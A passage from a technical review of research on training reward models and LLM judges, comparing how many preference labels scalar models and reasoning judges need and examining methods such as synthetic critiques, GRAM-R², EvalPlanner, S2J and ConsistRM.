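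| Lee and colleagues, trained generative judge | +3.1 | +19.8 | +1.4 | −1.7 |

Generative judges lead scalar models by a wide margin in mathematics in every experiment. A generative judge can work through the problem in writing and check each response against its own result, while a scalar model has to do this in a single pass through the network. Much of this ability predates the preference training. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the untrained judge already beat the trained scalar model by 13.9 points in mathematics, and training added another 5.9. In other domains, the lead is small, uneven or negative. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained only on the multilingual subset, their generative judge was 9.5 points better than the scalar model in mathematics but 9.0 points worse in chat.

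Hong and colleagues' HelpSteer3 test is the closest these studies come to testing transfer to human preferences, since RM-Bench measures little about taste. Their final judge beat the scalar model by 1.4 points overall. The lead came entirely from code, where the judge scored 80.3% and the scalar model 72.9%. The scalar model was slightly ahead on multilingual prompts and on science and engineering. On general prompts, the largest group, both scored 70.7%.

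## Experiments on how many labels are needed

The controlled experiments on transfer gave every design the same labels, so they compare accuracy fairly but don't show how many labels each design needed. Measuring that requires training each design several times on different amounts of data, which few researchers have done. Most claims that a judge is "data-efficient" are based on one finished model that used fewer pairs than a competing model.

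### Reading a label ratio off two curves

A proper measurement starts with one pool of labelled comparisons and nested subsets of it, so that the 1,000-pair set contains all of the 500-pair set. Nesting means that the larger set differs only by the added labels. Researchers then train both designs from the same base model on every subset, test them on the same held-out pairs, and plot accuracy against the number of labels. If *n*(*a*) is the number of labels at which a design first reaches accuracy *a*, the label ratio is

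$$\rho(a)=\frac{n_{\text{scalar}}(a)}{n_{\text{judge}}(a)}$$

A ratio of 4 means that the judge needs a quarter of the labels. The curves in this example are invented.

| Labels | Scalar reward model | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 66% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 71.5% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 72.5% |
| 16,000 | 75% | 73% |

The scalar model needs 2,000 labels to reach 66% accuracy and the judge needs 500, a ratio of 4. At 70%, the scalar model needs 4,000 and the judge 2,000, a ratio of 2. At 73%, the scalar model needs 8,000 and the judge 16,000, a ratio of 0.5. The judge never reaches 75%, so there is no ratio at that accuracy. Since the ratio varies this much within one experiment, a claim about how many fewer labels the judge needs should specify the target accuracy.

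The ratio is also sensitive to measurement error where a curve is flat. If accuracy rises by *s* points with each doubling of the labels, an error of *e* points in the measured accuracy multiplies the estimated number of labels by 2^(*e*/*s*). The scalar model gains four points per doubling as it approaches 70%, so a one-point error there changes its estimated label count by 19%. The judge gains half a point per doubling near 73%, so the same error changes its estimate by a factor of four.

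### Why 5,000 pairs against 500,000 proves little

A judge may match a scalar model with a hundredth of the labels because it started from a better language model. For example, a judge trained on 5,000 pairs might score 80%, while a scalar model trained on 500,000 pairs scores 79%. With the better starting model, the judge may have scored 78% before training on any pairs, and a scalar model built on that same language model might also reach 80% with 5,000.

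In the RewardBench 2 experiments of Malik and colleagues, changing only the base model made a difference of 7.9 points. If scores rise two points each time the number of labels doubles, a gain of that size would look like a fifteenfold reduction in the labels needed.

Most of the rival's 500,000 pairs may also be redundant. If its accuracy levelled off after 20,000, the total reflects how much data its developers had rather than how much the design needed. Checking this would require a curve of the rival's accuracy against the number of training pairs.

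### Critiques from another model

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each response, then trained a scalar reward model to read the response and its critique together. They trained models with and without critiques on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, and published a curve for each kind. They then asked how many pairs without critiques gave the same RewardBench score as 5,000 pairs with critiques.

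| Writer of the critiques | Plain pairs for the same score | Label ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or Llama 2 70B | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | over 40 |

Their summary claim that one pair with a critique is worth about 40 pairs without one matches only the GPT-4 Turbo row. With critiques from Command R+, the advantage shrinks as the data grows, and the two curves roughly meet at 200,000 pairs.

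Models with equal overall scores can also have very different strengths. With 5,000 pairs and Command R+ critiques, the scalar model got only 31% of RewardBench's easy chat pairs right, well below chance, while models trained on more pairs reached 91%. The critiques raised its scores on reasoning and trick questions enough to make up for this, so the models with equal scores at 5,000 and 90,000 pairs would fail on different prompts.

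The critiques reflect the judgement of the model that wrote them, so some of the reduction in labels may come from distillation, the transfer of one model's knowledge to another. Ye and colleagues argue against this because Command R+ did badly when they asked it to score responses directly from 0 to 10, getting only 7% of reasoning pairs right. But they counted ties as errors, as in RMGAP, so the test understates how well Command R+ could judge responses.

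When Ye and colleagues switched the scalar model's base to Command R, which had already trained on a large amount of preference data, critiques from all six writers lowered accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning. With Command R+ critiques, reasoning accuracy fell from 90.3% to 72.8%. The critiques seem to supply knowledge about preferences that a preference-tuned model already has. Most generative judges start from such a model, so developers shouldn't expect a ratio of 18 or 40 when training them.

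### Unlabelled response pairs

GRAM, the answer-only judge whose loss was derived earlier, replaces some labels with response pairs that nobody has judged. In its first stage, the model learns to write both responses to a prompt:

$$-\log\pi(y_a\mid x)-\log\pi(y_b\mid x,y_a)$$

The second term trains it to write one response given the other, which Wang, Gan and colleagues expect to teach it something about how responses differ. Leaving out that term lowered the RewardBench score by 1.9 points, and skipping the whole stage lowered it by 3.9. Accuracy rose most between zero and 200,000 unlabelled pairs. These pairs came from a labelled dataset with the labels hidden, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on rougher data.

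The researchers then adapted GRAM to two narrower tasks, choosing the better summary and choosing the less harmful response, using up to 10,000 labels for each. They plot the results for both tasks and conclude that 1,000 to 3,000 labels are enough. The table shows the accuracies they state for summaries, along with those from a smaller experiment on the first stage.

| Training before the summary labels | Summary labels | Accuracy |
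|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 56.5% |
| 100,000 unlabelled pairs, summaries removed | 5,000 | 67.4% |
| 100,000 unlabelled pairs, some of them summaries | 5,000 | 71.6% |
| 100,000 unlabelled pairs, all summaries | 5,000 | 74.7% |
| Full GRAM | 3,000 | 75.6% |
| None | 92,000 | 77.8% |

The four rows with 5,000 labels are good evidence that the first stage helps. It added 11 points even with no summaries in it, and 18 points with nothing else.

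Wang, Gan and colleagues emphasise the comparison between 3,000 and 92,000 labels, but it is weaker. The two accuracies differ by 2.2 points, so the label ratio at equal accuracy is below 31. More importantly, full GRAM had already trained on 400,000 general preference labels, so in total it used over four times as many labels as the model it nearly matched. Some of those general labels may even have covered the same task, because the general data included summaries.

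A developer with many tasks could still need fewer labels with GRAM, because the 400,000 labels are needed only once. If every task resembled this one, GRAM would need 400,000 labels plus 3,000 per task, compared with 92,000 per task without it. With five or more tasks, GRAM would use fewer labels in total, at slightly lower accuracy.

Wang, Gan and colleagues compared GRAM's plain baselines using 40,000 and 400,000 labels. At both sizes, the scalar model did better on familiar pairs and the answer-only judge did better on RewardBench. Any saving in labels would therefore be on unfamiliar prompts.

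### Unlabelled pairs with written rationales

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, a reasoning judge. Each pair in its training data needs a rationale, which a second model writes.

This rationale writer is Qwen3-14B, trained on the 40,500 pairs of HelpSteer3 and their written explanations. It reads a prompt, two responses and the preferred verdict, then writes a justification for that verdict. For each pair it writes four, and a scoring rule picks one. If *s* is the comparison, *l* the label and *z* the rationale, the score is

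$$\text{Score}(s,l,z)=-\frac{\log\pi(z\mid s,l)}{\log\pi(z)}$$

The score is at most zero, and higher is better. In an invented example, the generic rationale "Response A is clearer and more helpful" has a log-probability of −50 given the comparison and −55 without it, so its score is −0.91. A rationale that points out a wrong date in response B has log-probabilities of −60 and −120, so its score is −0.50. The rule picks the second rationale, although it is less probable, because the comparison raises its probability more.

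Wang, Mu and colleagues justify the rule with Bayes' theorem, but the theorem as they write it would add log π(*z*), and they subtract it. The subtraction still makes sense, because log π(*z* | *s*, *l*) − log π(*z*) measures how strongly a rationale is tied to its comparison. Using a ratio instead of a difference stops long rationales from winning merely because they have more words. Neither version checks whether the rationale is true, so one that describes an invented error in response B could score as well as one that describes a real error.

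Training then runs in four steps.

1. The writer adds rationales to a million labelled pairs from existing datasets, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trains on the result.
2. This judge predicts verdicts for 750,000 unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Several predictions per pair go to a majority vote. Filters remove malformed and overlong outputs and keep the 500,000 pairs with the most confident verdicts.
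3. The writer adds rationales to these pseudo-labelled pairs, and the judge retrains on everything so far. Steps 2 and 3 run three times, with new pairs each time.
4. The judge trains on HelpSteer3 with its human explanations.

Keeping 500,000 pairs per round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. The researchers attribute the drop at 700,000 to errors in the less confident pseudo-labels.

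This is self-training only in a loose sense, because the judge supplies the pseudo-labels but a model nearly twice its size supplies the rationales. The researchers trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version on the larger judge's data, so the smaller judge generated none of its own training data.

On RM-Bench, GRAM-R² beat a scalar model by 10.1 points and an answer-only judge by 6.9, both trained on the million labelled pairs. Those gains are with 16 votes per pair; with one vote, they are 9.7 and 6.5 points.

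| Model, all from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, a million labels | 76.0% |
| Answer-only judge, a million labels | 79.2% |
| GRAM-R² without any rationales | 80.4% |
| GRAM-R² without the million labelled pairs | 82.6% |
| GRAM-R² with the judge's own rationales on unlabelled pairs | 84.1% |
| Full GRAM-R² | 85.7% |

Adding 1.5 million pseudo-labels without rationales improved on the answer-only judge by 1.2 points, which is within sampling error. The information limit would suggest such a small gain. Including rationales added another 5.3 points. The judge's own rationales worked almost as well as the writer's, and the remaining gap may come from selection, because the researchers chose the writer's rationales by score and the judge's at random.

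The result for the model trained without the million labelled pairs is the most relevant to how many labels are needed, although Wang, Mu and colleagues emphasize it less. That model used only the HelpSteer3 labels and unlabelled data, and it beat both plain models. At face value, 40,500 labels did better than a million, which is at least 25 times as many.

Part of this probably comes from better labels. The plain models were not trained on HelpSteer3, and no row shows the effect of HelpSteer3 without the unlabelled pairs or the rationales. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a scalar model on HelpSteer3 alone, and it scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, though it had 70 billion parameters. Each HelpSteer3 label also took more work, since people had to write an explanation with it.

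The choice of model to write the rationales made a surprisingly large difference. The researchers gave the judge 100,000 labelled pairs each time and changed only the writer. RM-Bench accuracy was 74.3% with the trained Qwen3-14B as writer, but 64.7% with GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained for the job. The lower figure is close to the 63.8% that Hong and colleagues measured for the same Llama model without any training. Rationales from a trained Llama 3.1 8B led to higher accuracy than those from a trained Qwen3-8B (72.6% against 69.3%). This fits the suspicion of Mahan and colleagues that a judge learns best from rationales it could have written itself. In their experiments, however, rationales transferred badly when the writer had been given the verdict, as every writer was here. Training the writer on human explanations may explain the difference.

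Wang, Mu and colleagues tested adaptation to a new task with 1,000 to 4,000 labels for science and engineering and 2,000 to 8,000 for code. They report that GRAM-R² led at every label count. They plot the results but state only one difference, a 17.1-point lead with 1,000 science labels over an answer-only judge trained from scratch on those labels.

The training subsets and test pairs both come from HelpSteer3. The rationale writer had already trained on that dataset, and so had the judge if the researchers adapted the finished model. GRAM-R² may therefore have been exposed to the 1,000 labels, and thousands like them, before the experiment, so the curve doesn't measure the label ratio for a task that is new to the model.

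The absolute scores on JudgeBench are also hard to trust. The plain 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 88.2% on the benchmark's knowledge questions, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored 59.1%. Overlap between the million training pairs and the benchmark could explain the gap, as could a difference in scoring. Either would affect all three designs, so it gives little reason to doubt their ranking.

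### Many rationales from a few constructed pairs

A developer can also spend more computation on each pair. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalPlanner, a judge whose rationale begins with a plan written from the instruction alone and then applies that plan to the two responses. When the instruction is to extract only a restaurant's name and type, the plan includes a check for extra attributes, and the judge rejects the response that also lists the price and location.

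The training pairs need no preference labels. For chat prompts, a model answers both the original instruction and an altered one, and the answer to the altered one counts as worse. For mathematics, known answers separate right solutions from wrong ones. The judge samples five plans per pair and eight executions per plan, four in each response order. These samples serve as the right and wrong rationales for DPO.

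Saha and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and report three points on RewardBench.

| Constructed pairs | Rounds of DPO | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 92.3% |
| 22,000 | 1 | 92.5% |
| 22,000 (5,000, then 17,000) | 2 | 93.9% |

Training on four times as many pairs added 0.2 points, a negligible gain. A second round, with new rationales sampled from the improved judge, added 1.4 points, about the size of the margin of error. Either the judge had already learned most of what it could from the first 5,000 pairs, or its RewardBench score was too close to the ceiling to show further improvement.

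A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the rationales. With 2,500 mathematics prompts, training on the verdict alone raised the score from 84.0% to 86.2%. Imitating correct rationales gave 86.8%, and adding DPO gave 90.5%. Rationales therefore added 4.3 points over verdict-only training with the same number of pairs, but only when the judge also learned from incorrect rationales through DPO. Saha and colleagues did not train the verdict-only judge on larger sets, so it is unknown how many more pairs it would have needed to reach 90.5%.

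EvalPlanner was also compared with judges that used 80,000 and 680,000 pairs and at least had the same base model. It beat Skywork-Critic, the 80,000-pair judge, by 0.6 points on RewardBench and 5.9 on RM-Bench, but Skywork-Critic led by 6.2 on JudgeBench. Whether the extra pairs seem worth having therefore depends on the benchmark.

The results available for two related judges cover only the finished models. Saha and colleagues list Critic-RM, which writes critiques and gives scalar scores, at 90.5% on RewardBench, but don't say how many training pairs it used. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns both checkable and open-ended prompts into judging tasks with a known verdict and trains a judge on them by reinforcement learning. The judge outlines criteria, writes its own reference answer and rechecks the responses. It beat o1-mini, and on some benchmarks it also beat the larger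 DeepSeek-R1. But these models have different training histories, so comparing them can't show how many labels one needs relative to another.

### Rewarding the judge for solving the problem

A judge may need fewer labels if it makes better use of what it already knows. *S2J* (Sun, Yu et al., 2025) found that language models misjudged 15% to 35% of the problems they could solve themselves. Judging accuracy rose to about 95% when the prompt included the correct answer. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but often failed to apply it.

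S2J ("Solve-to-Judge") makes the judge answer the prompt before comparing the responses. Reinforcement learning gives the judge a reward of 0.5 for a correct verdict and another 0.5 for a good answer. On mathematics and factual questions, a program checks the answer. On open-ended prompts, a separate scalar reward model scores the answer, and the judge gets the second 0.5 if that score is closer to the better response's score than to the worse one's. If the scalar model ranks the two responses wrongly, the answer reward is zero for that pair.

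S2J, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs, averaged 72.7% over four benchmarks. RM-R1, trained from the same base model on 72,700 pairs, averaged 71.3%, and RRM, trained from a related base model on 112,000 pairs, averaged 68.4%. These figures compare only finished models, but Sun and colleagues also trained a control on the same 20,000 pairs, rewarding only the verdict.

| Judge | Pairs | PPE, known answers | PPE, user votes |
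|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 20,000 | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| S2J | 20,000 | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| RM-R1 | 72,700 | 62.0% | 65.2% |

On questions with known answers, the control matched RM-R1 with just over a quarter of the training pairs. This saving therefore doesn't depend on the solving reward, and may come from the choice of pairs or the training settings. Adding the solving reward raised the score by another 3.0 points. On user votes it raised the score by 1.6 points, but RM-R1 still scored slightly higher than both the control and the model trained with the solving reward. The researchers tested at most 512 pairs from any subset, which gives a margin of error of about four points on one subset, so the differences on user votes could be due to chance.

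In S2J's experiments with different training mixes, answer keys replaced preference labels for judging correctness but not for judging taste. Training on mathematics alone raised the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers to 62.8%, but lowered its agreement with user votes from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding factual questions brought agreement back to 59.8%. Agreement exceeded the untrained model's 60.4% only when the researchers added human preferences from HelpSteer3.

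Sun and colleagues call the process "self-evolving" because it uses no rationales from a stronger model. But a 32-billion-parameter model wrote some of the responses, and the process also uses a scalar reward model trained on preference data that the count of 20,000 pairs doesn't include.

### Using labels only to choose criteria

A developer would need the fewest labels to choose only the written criteria in the judge's prompt, without changing its weights. The wording can matter as much as some training does. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, judges scored 83.9% on RewardBench when they learned from a list of criteria, 84.8% when they learned from verification questions, and 86.8% when they learned from free-form plans.

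Suppose one set of criteria is right on 75% of pairs and another on 65%, and they disagree on 30%. With 48 labelled pairs, the better set scores higher about nine times in ten. If the true gap in accuracy is four percentage points instead of ten, it scores higher only about seven times in ten, not much better than chance.

Trying many candidates also inflates the measured accuracy of the best one. If twenty sets of criteria are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the best of them will score about 82% on 48 pairs by luck. A few dozen labels are thus enough to reject bad criteria, but the developer needs a few hundred fresh ones to measure the chosen set's accuracy.

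### What takes the place of the labels

Each of these methods needs fewer labels but uses more of some other input. The table counts the main inputs, excluding any preference data used to train the base models.

| Method | Outside labels or answers | Other training inputs | Text written for each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic critiques | 5,000 labels | 10,000 critiques by another model | Two critiques by that model |
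| GRAM | 400,000 general labels, plus 3,000 for the new task | 400,000 unlabelled pairs | One token |
| GRAM-R² | 40,500 labels with explanations, a million without | 1.5 million unlabelled pairs, about 10 million sampled rationales | One rationale, or 16 for the best score |
| EvalPlanner | Answers to mathematics problems | 22,000 constructed pairs, about 870,000 sampled rationales | A plan and its execution |
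| S2J | 20,000 labelled pairs, some with answer keys | Sampled solutions and verdicts, a trained scalar reward model | A solution and an analysis |

Sampling rationales is cheap compared with paying people. Even if every EvalPlanner rationale ran to 2,048 tokens, the limit Saha and colleagues set for testing, the total would be about 1.8 billion tokens, which a developer pays for once.

The text in the last column has to be generated again for every comparison. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens per verdict produces as much text in 1.8 million comparisons as EvalPlanner's whole training set contains, or in about 110,000 comparisons if it uses 16 votes for each. GRAM outputs only one token and a scalar model only one number, so neither needs this extra text. Written reasoning is probably worth the added computation for a judge that ranks a few thousand responses, since it reduces the number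 of labels needed. If the judge has to score millions of responses, collecting the extra labels for a scalar model may be cheaper.

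## Training a judge with no preference labels

Some researchers train judges without preference labels, either by constructing pairs in which one response should be worse or by having the judge vote on unlabelled pairs.

### Building a pair with a known loser

In Self-Taught Evaluators, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues make the worse response by answering a slightly different question. Their method has four steps.

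1. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, sorts real user instructions from WildChat by type. The researchers keep 20,582 that call for reasoning.
2. Mixtral answers each instruction. It then writes a related instruction with a different meaning and answers that one too. The second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction.
3. A judge compares each pair 15 times. The researchers keep one randomly chosen rationale that reached the expected verdict, and drop the pair if there is none.
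4. Llama 3 70B Instruct trains on the kept rationales. The new judge then repeats step 3, and each round of training starts again from the original Llama.

Suppose the original instruction is the earlier request for two species that live in the ocean. The altered instruction might ask for two species that live in rivers, and "Beaver and piranha" would answer it well. That answer is wrong for the original instruction, but a judge couldn't tell from its style or length.

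Some of the judge's training data came from another model, Mixtral, which wrote all the responses and the first-round rationales. When Llama wrote both, the judge's first-round score on RewardBench was 81.4% instead of 83.9%.

| Training of Llama 3 70B | RewardBench | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Constructed pairs, 1 round | 83.9% | 98.3% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
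| Constructed pairs, 4 rounds | 87.7% | 98.0% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 82.2% |
| Constructed pairs, 5 rounds | 88.3% | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| Human labels, 1 round | 85.6% | 96.9% | 70.0% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Human labels, 4 rounds | 87.0% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Human labels, scalar reward model | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |

(The four categories in the first row average 76.1%, so the like-for-like gain is about 12 points, slightly less than the overall scores suggest.)

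The judge trained without labels scored 88.3% after five rounds of training, and the judge trained on the roughly 10,000 labels of HelpSteer2 scored 85.6% after one. After one round each, the judge trained on human labels was ahead by 1.7 points. After four, the judge trained on constructed pairs was ahead by 0.7, which is within sampling error. The scalar reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored slightly higher than either judge. Constructed pairs seem to have worked about as well as 10,000 human labels on this benchmark.

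Wang, Kulikov and colleagues suggest that the judge got worse on easy chat because its training prompts were hard. But the drop is only about four pairs out of 358, and the judge trained on human labels declined more. It is more surprising that reasoning improved least among the other categories, since every training prompt came from the reasoning group.

### Whether constructed errors resemble real ones

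The judge improved most on RewardBench's hard chat section, by 25 points, and part of that section closely resembles the training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set for judges. In two groups of its adversarial pairs, the bad answer responds to a closely related but different instruction, which GPT-4 wrote for one of the groups. Lambert and colleagues included LLMBar pairs in the hard chat section, so those pairs test the judge on the same kind of error it trained on.

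The similarity can't be the whole explanation. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained the judge on WildChat's coding prompts instead of its reasoning prompts, its hard chat score was 55.9%, lower than with no training.

Tests against human preferences are a better measure of how far the skill transfers. The judge agreed with human votes on MT-Bench conversations 77.8% of the time before training, 79.0% after one round and 78.9% after five. On HelpSteer2's validation pairs, agreement rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Training did improve the judge's agreement with people, but by much less than one would expect from its RewardBench score.

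Some constructed pairs barely contain an error. In an example from the paper, the user asks for the "difference in percentage" between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses do the same calculation and give 35%, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge picks the first, praising its term as more specific. If anything, "increase" is the better word for a figure calculated relative to the starting value. Training on this pair teaches the judge to justify a preference with a distinction that hardly matters.

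Constructed data can also contain unintended faults. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test set in Turkish and English that paired true answers with made-up ones. A limit on output length cut one model's made-up answers to a few words. As a result, one judge's accuracy appeared to differ by 32 points between the languages. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500, but vanished once the limit was corrected. Statistical checks had missed the fault, and only reading the raw answers exposed it. In a training set, the same fault could teach a judge to reject short answers.

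Even realistic synthetic errors may not be enough to train a judge. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the injected errors covered nearly all the kinds of mistake that the model made by itself in multiplication, but training on them did not teach it to correct its own work. Correcting an error is harder than choosing between two responses, so this is only weak evidence that judges trained on such errors would also fail.

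### A judge of images and text

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* extends the approach to responses about images. The judge, Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct, generates responses to up to 100,000 prompts. For captions and long answers, it writes a second version with altered details, such as a different number or colour. For questions with short answers, it responds 16 times. If at least five responses agree, the most common answer becomes the preferred response, and a different answer, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

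The judge then compares each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep a pair only if the judge reaches the expected verdict both times. The share of pairs that passed rose from 19% before training to 43% by the fourth round. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and category | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, average | 38.3% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% |
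| General instructions | 29.7% | 39.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% | 50.3% |
| Hallucination | 30.4% | 36.2% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| Reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% | 58.0% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 49.9% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| General | 59.0% | 62.5% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Knowledge | 50.6% | 53.2% | 50.6% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Reasoning | 51.7% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
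| Safety | 31.7% | 28.9% | 30.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| Questions about images | 56.5% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives 51% for the final VL-RewardBench average.)

The judge generally improved on the kinds of error in its training data. Training responses with altered details resemble hallucinations, and the judge's hallucination score rose by 21 points. The researchers made no harmful responses for training, and the judge still gets two in three safety pairs wrong. It also had trouble with new kinds of image. Its accuracy at judging correctness fell from 58% to 52% on NoCaps, which the researchers describe as more visually varied than their training images, but rose from 54% to 64% on another set.

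The hallucination score fell by ten points between the second and third rounds, then recovered most of the loss. The researchers stopped training when scores on these two benchmarks levelled off, so the choice of the final judge depended partly on the benchmarks' labels.

For short-answer questions in the paper, pairs built from the model's most common answer (majority vote) produced a better judge than pairs built from the known correct answer. This result is hard to interpret. More majority-vote pairs passed the filter, which accounts for part of the advantage. But a higher pass rate doesn't mean the pairs are better, because a model is likely to prefer an answer it usually gives, right or wrong.

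### Using the judge's votes as labels

A judge can also train on its own majority votes about existing pairs, as Wang, Mu and colleagues did with GRAM-R² after training it on labelled pairs. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, does it without labels. *TTVS* (2026) writes the method in two formulas. If *a_j* is the answer in sample *j* of *N*, the pseudo-label and reward are

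$$\tilde y=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a],\qquad r_j=\mathbb{1}[a_j=\tilde y]$$

A judge's answer is its verdict. If five of eight verdicts favour A, each of those gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.77 and −1.29, so training pushes the judge towards A whether or not A is better. A unanimous vote produces no update under this reward, so only pairs that split the verdicts change the judge, and the majority is least reliable on those pairs. For the uneven judge in the earlier voting example, a five-to-three majority would be right only 65% of the time, less often than a single verdict on an average pair.

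Much of the evidence for TTRL comes from mathematics, where a wrong majority vote does less damage than it does for a judge. Suppose that four of ten solutions give 12, three give 15, two give 9 and one gives the correct answer, 20. The vote picks 12, but the solutions ending in 15 and 9 still correctly get zero, so half the rewards are right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) calls such cases "lucky hits" and measures the accuracy of the rewards separately from that of the labels. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so when its majority is wrong, every reward for that pair is wrong.

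### ConsistRM: voting with a memory

Liang and colleagues designed ConsistRM to make such votes more stable. Each verdict *v_j* is +1 or −1, depending on which response the judge prefers. For each pair, the method averages the current verdicts and, separately, the labels that it gave the pair on earlier passes through the data:

$$s_{\text{now}}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j,\qquad s_{\text{past}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\hat y^{(i)},\qquad \hat y^{(n)}=\operatorname{sgn}(s_{\text{now}}+s_{\text{past}})$$

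If three of eight current verdicts are +1, the current average is −0.25. If three of the four earlier labels were +1, the memory is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label stays at +1 even though most current verdicts are −1. The method abstains only when the sum is exactly zero, in which case the label is 0 and every sample gets a reward of zero.

For a label of +1 or −1, the reward is

$$r_j=\hat y\,v_j+0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[v_j=\hat y\ \text{and rationale } j \text{ is among the most typical}]$$

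The reward is 1 for a verdict that agrees with the label, −1 for one that disagrees, and −5 for output in the wrong format. The method finds typical rationales by embedding each one with a separate model and ranking them by their similarity to the rest.

GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. If all eight verdicts agree and four rationales earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1. On unanimous pairs, the whole update therefore trains the judge to write a more typical rationale.

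The memory rule also makes a pair's first label very hard to reverse. If that label is +1, the memory on the next pass is +1, and since the current average can't be below −1, their sum can't be negative. Even eight verdicts for the other response only make the method abstain, so the label can't be reversed until a later pass. Liang and colleagues made four passes.

Their ablations suggest that this stability helps. With Qwen3-8B, the full method averaged 73.5% over five benchmarks. Without the memory, it averaged 70.4%, slightly worse than the untrained model. Without the current votes, each pair kept its first label from the untrained model, and the average was 72.3%. Fixed labels therefore worked better than labels that changed with the judge.

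### Where ConsistRM's data came from, and how far its lead goes

ConsistRM's training prompts and responses came from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset. Liang and colleagues didn't train on the labels, but they used them to select the data. They removed every pair that the untrained model judged correctly in all eight samples, which left 12,098 pairs for Qwen3-8B. Using the labels this way conflicts somewhat with their claim that the method needs no human annotation. The selection probably didn't make the pseudo-labels more accurate, since it removed the pairs where the votes were most reliable.

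That makes the reported label accuracy surprising. Measured against the human labels, the pseudo-labels were 80.25% accurate at the start and 91.50% accurate after 320 training steps. If the selection began with all 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, the first votes would have matched about 94% of the labels in the whole dataset, but the best judge that Hong and colleagues trained reached 73.3% on HelpSteer3. A smaller starting pool or a different way of measuring accuracy might explain the gap. Until the gap is explained, the rise to 91.5% is weak evidence that the loop corrects its own errors.

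| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | PPE, user votes | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.6% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 54.3% | 70.9% |
| GRPO with human labels | 85.4% | 65.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.4% | 72.5% |
| TTRL | 85.3% | 65.0% | 77.4% | 74.2% | 56.8% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM without the bonus | 84.9% | 64.8% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM | 85.6% | 67.7% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 56.9% | 73.5% |

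ConsistRM beat training with human labels by one point on average, but only with its bonus for typical rationales. The pseudo-labels alone did slightly worse than the human labels. A developer could also add the bonus to training with human labels, but Liang and colleagues did not test that combination. With Qwen3-4B, the pseudo-labels alone scored half a point higher than the human labels, so the two sources look about equal.

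Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. Two of their tables also give different scores for the same Qwen3-8B judge: 56.9% or 55.9% on JudgeBench, and 78.3% or 79.2% on RM-Bench. These differences are about as large as the average lead over human labels. However, the lead appears on four base models, at 1.0 to 1.6 points, which makes pure chance less likely.

The best evidence of transfer to ordinary users' choices comes from PPE, where ConsistRM gained 3.9 points without training on any of the site's votes. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, ConsistRM scored a point lower on PPE than training with human labels did.

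### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a whole dataset at once. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model could predict from one another. For a dataset *D* with examples *x_i* and labels *y_i*, it tries to maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labels})-(\text{number of contradictions})$$

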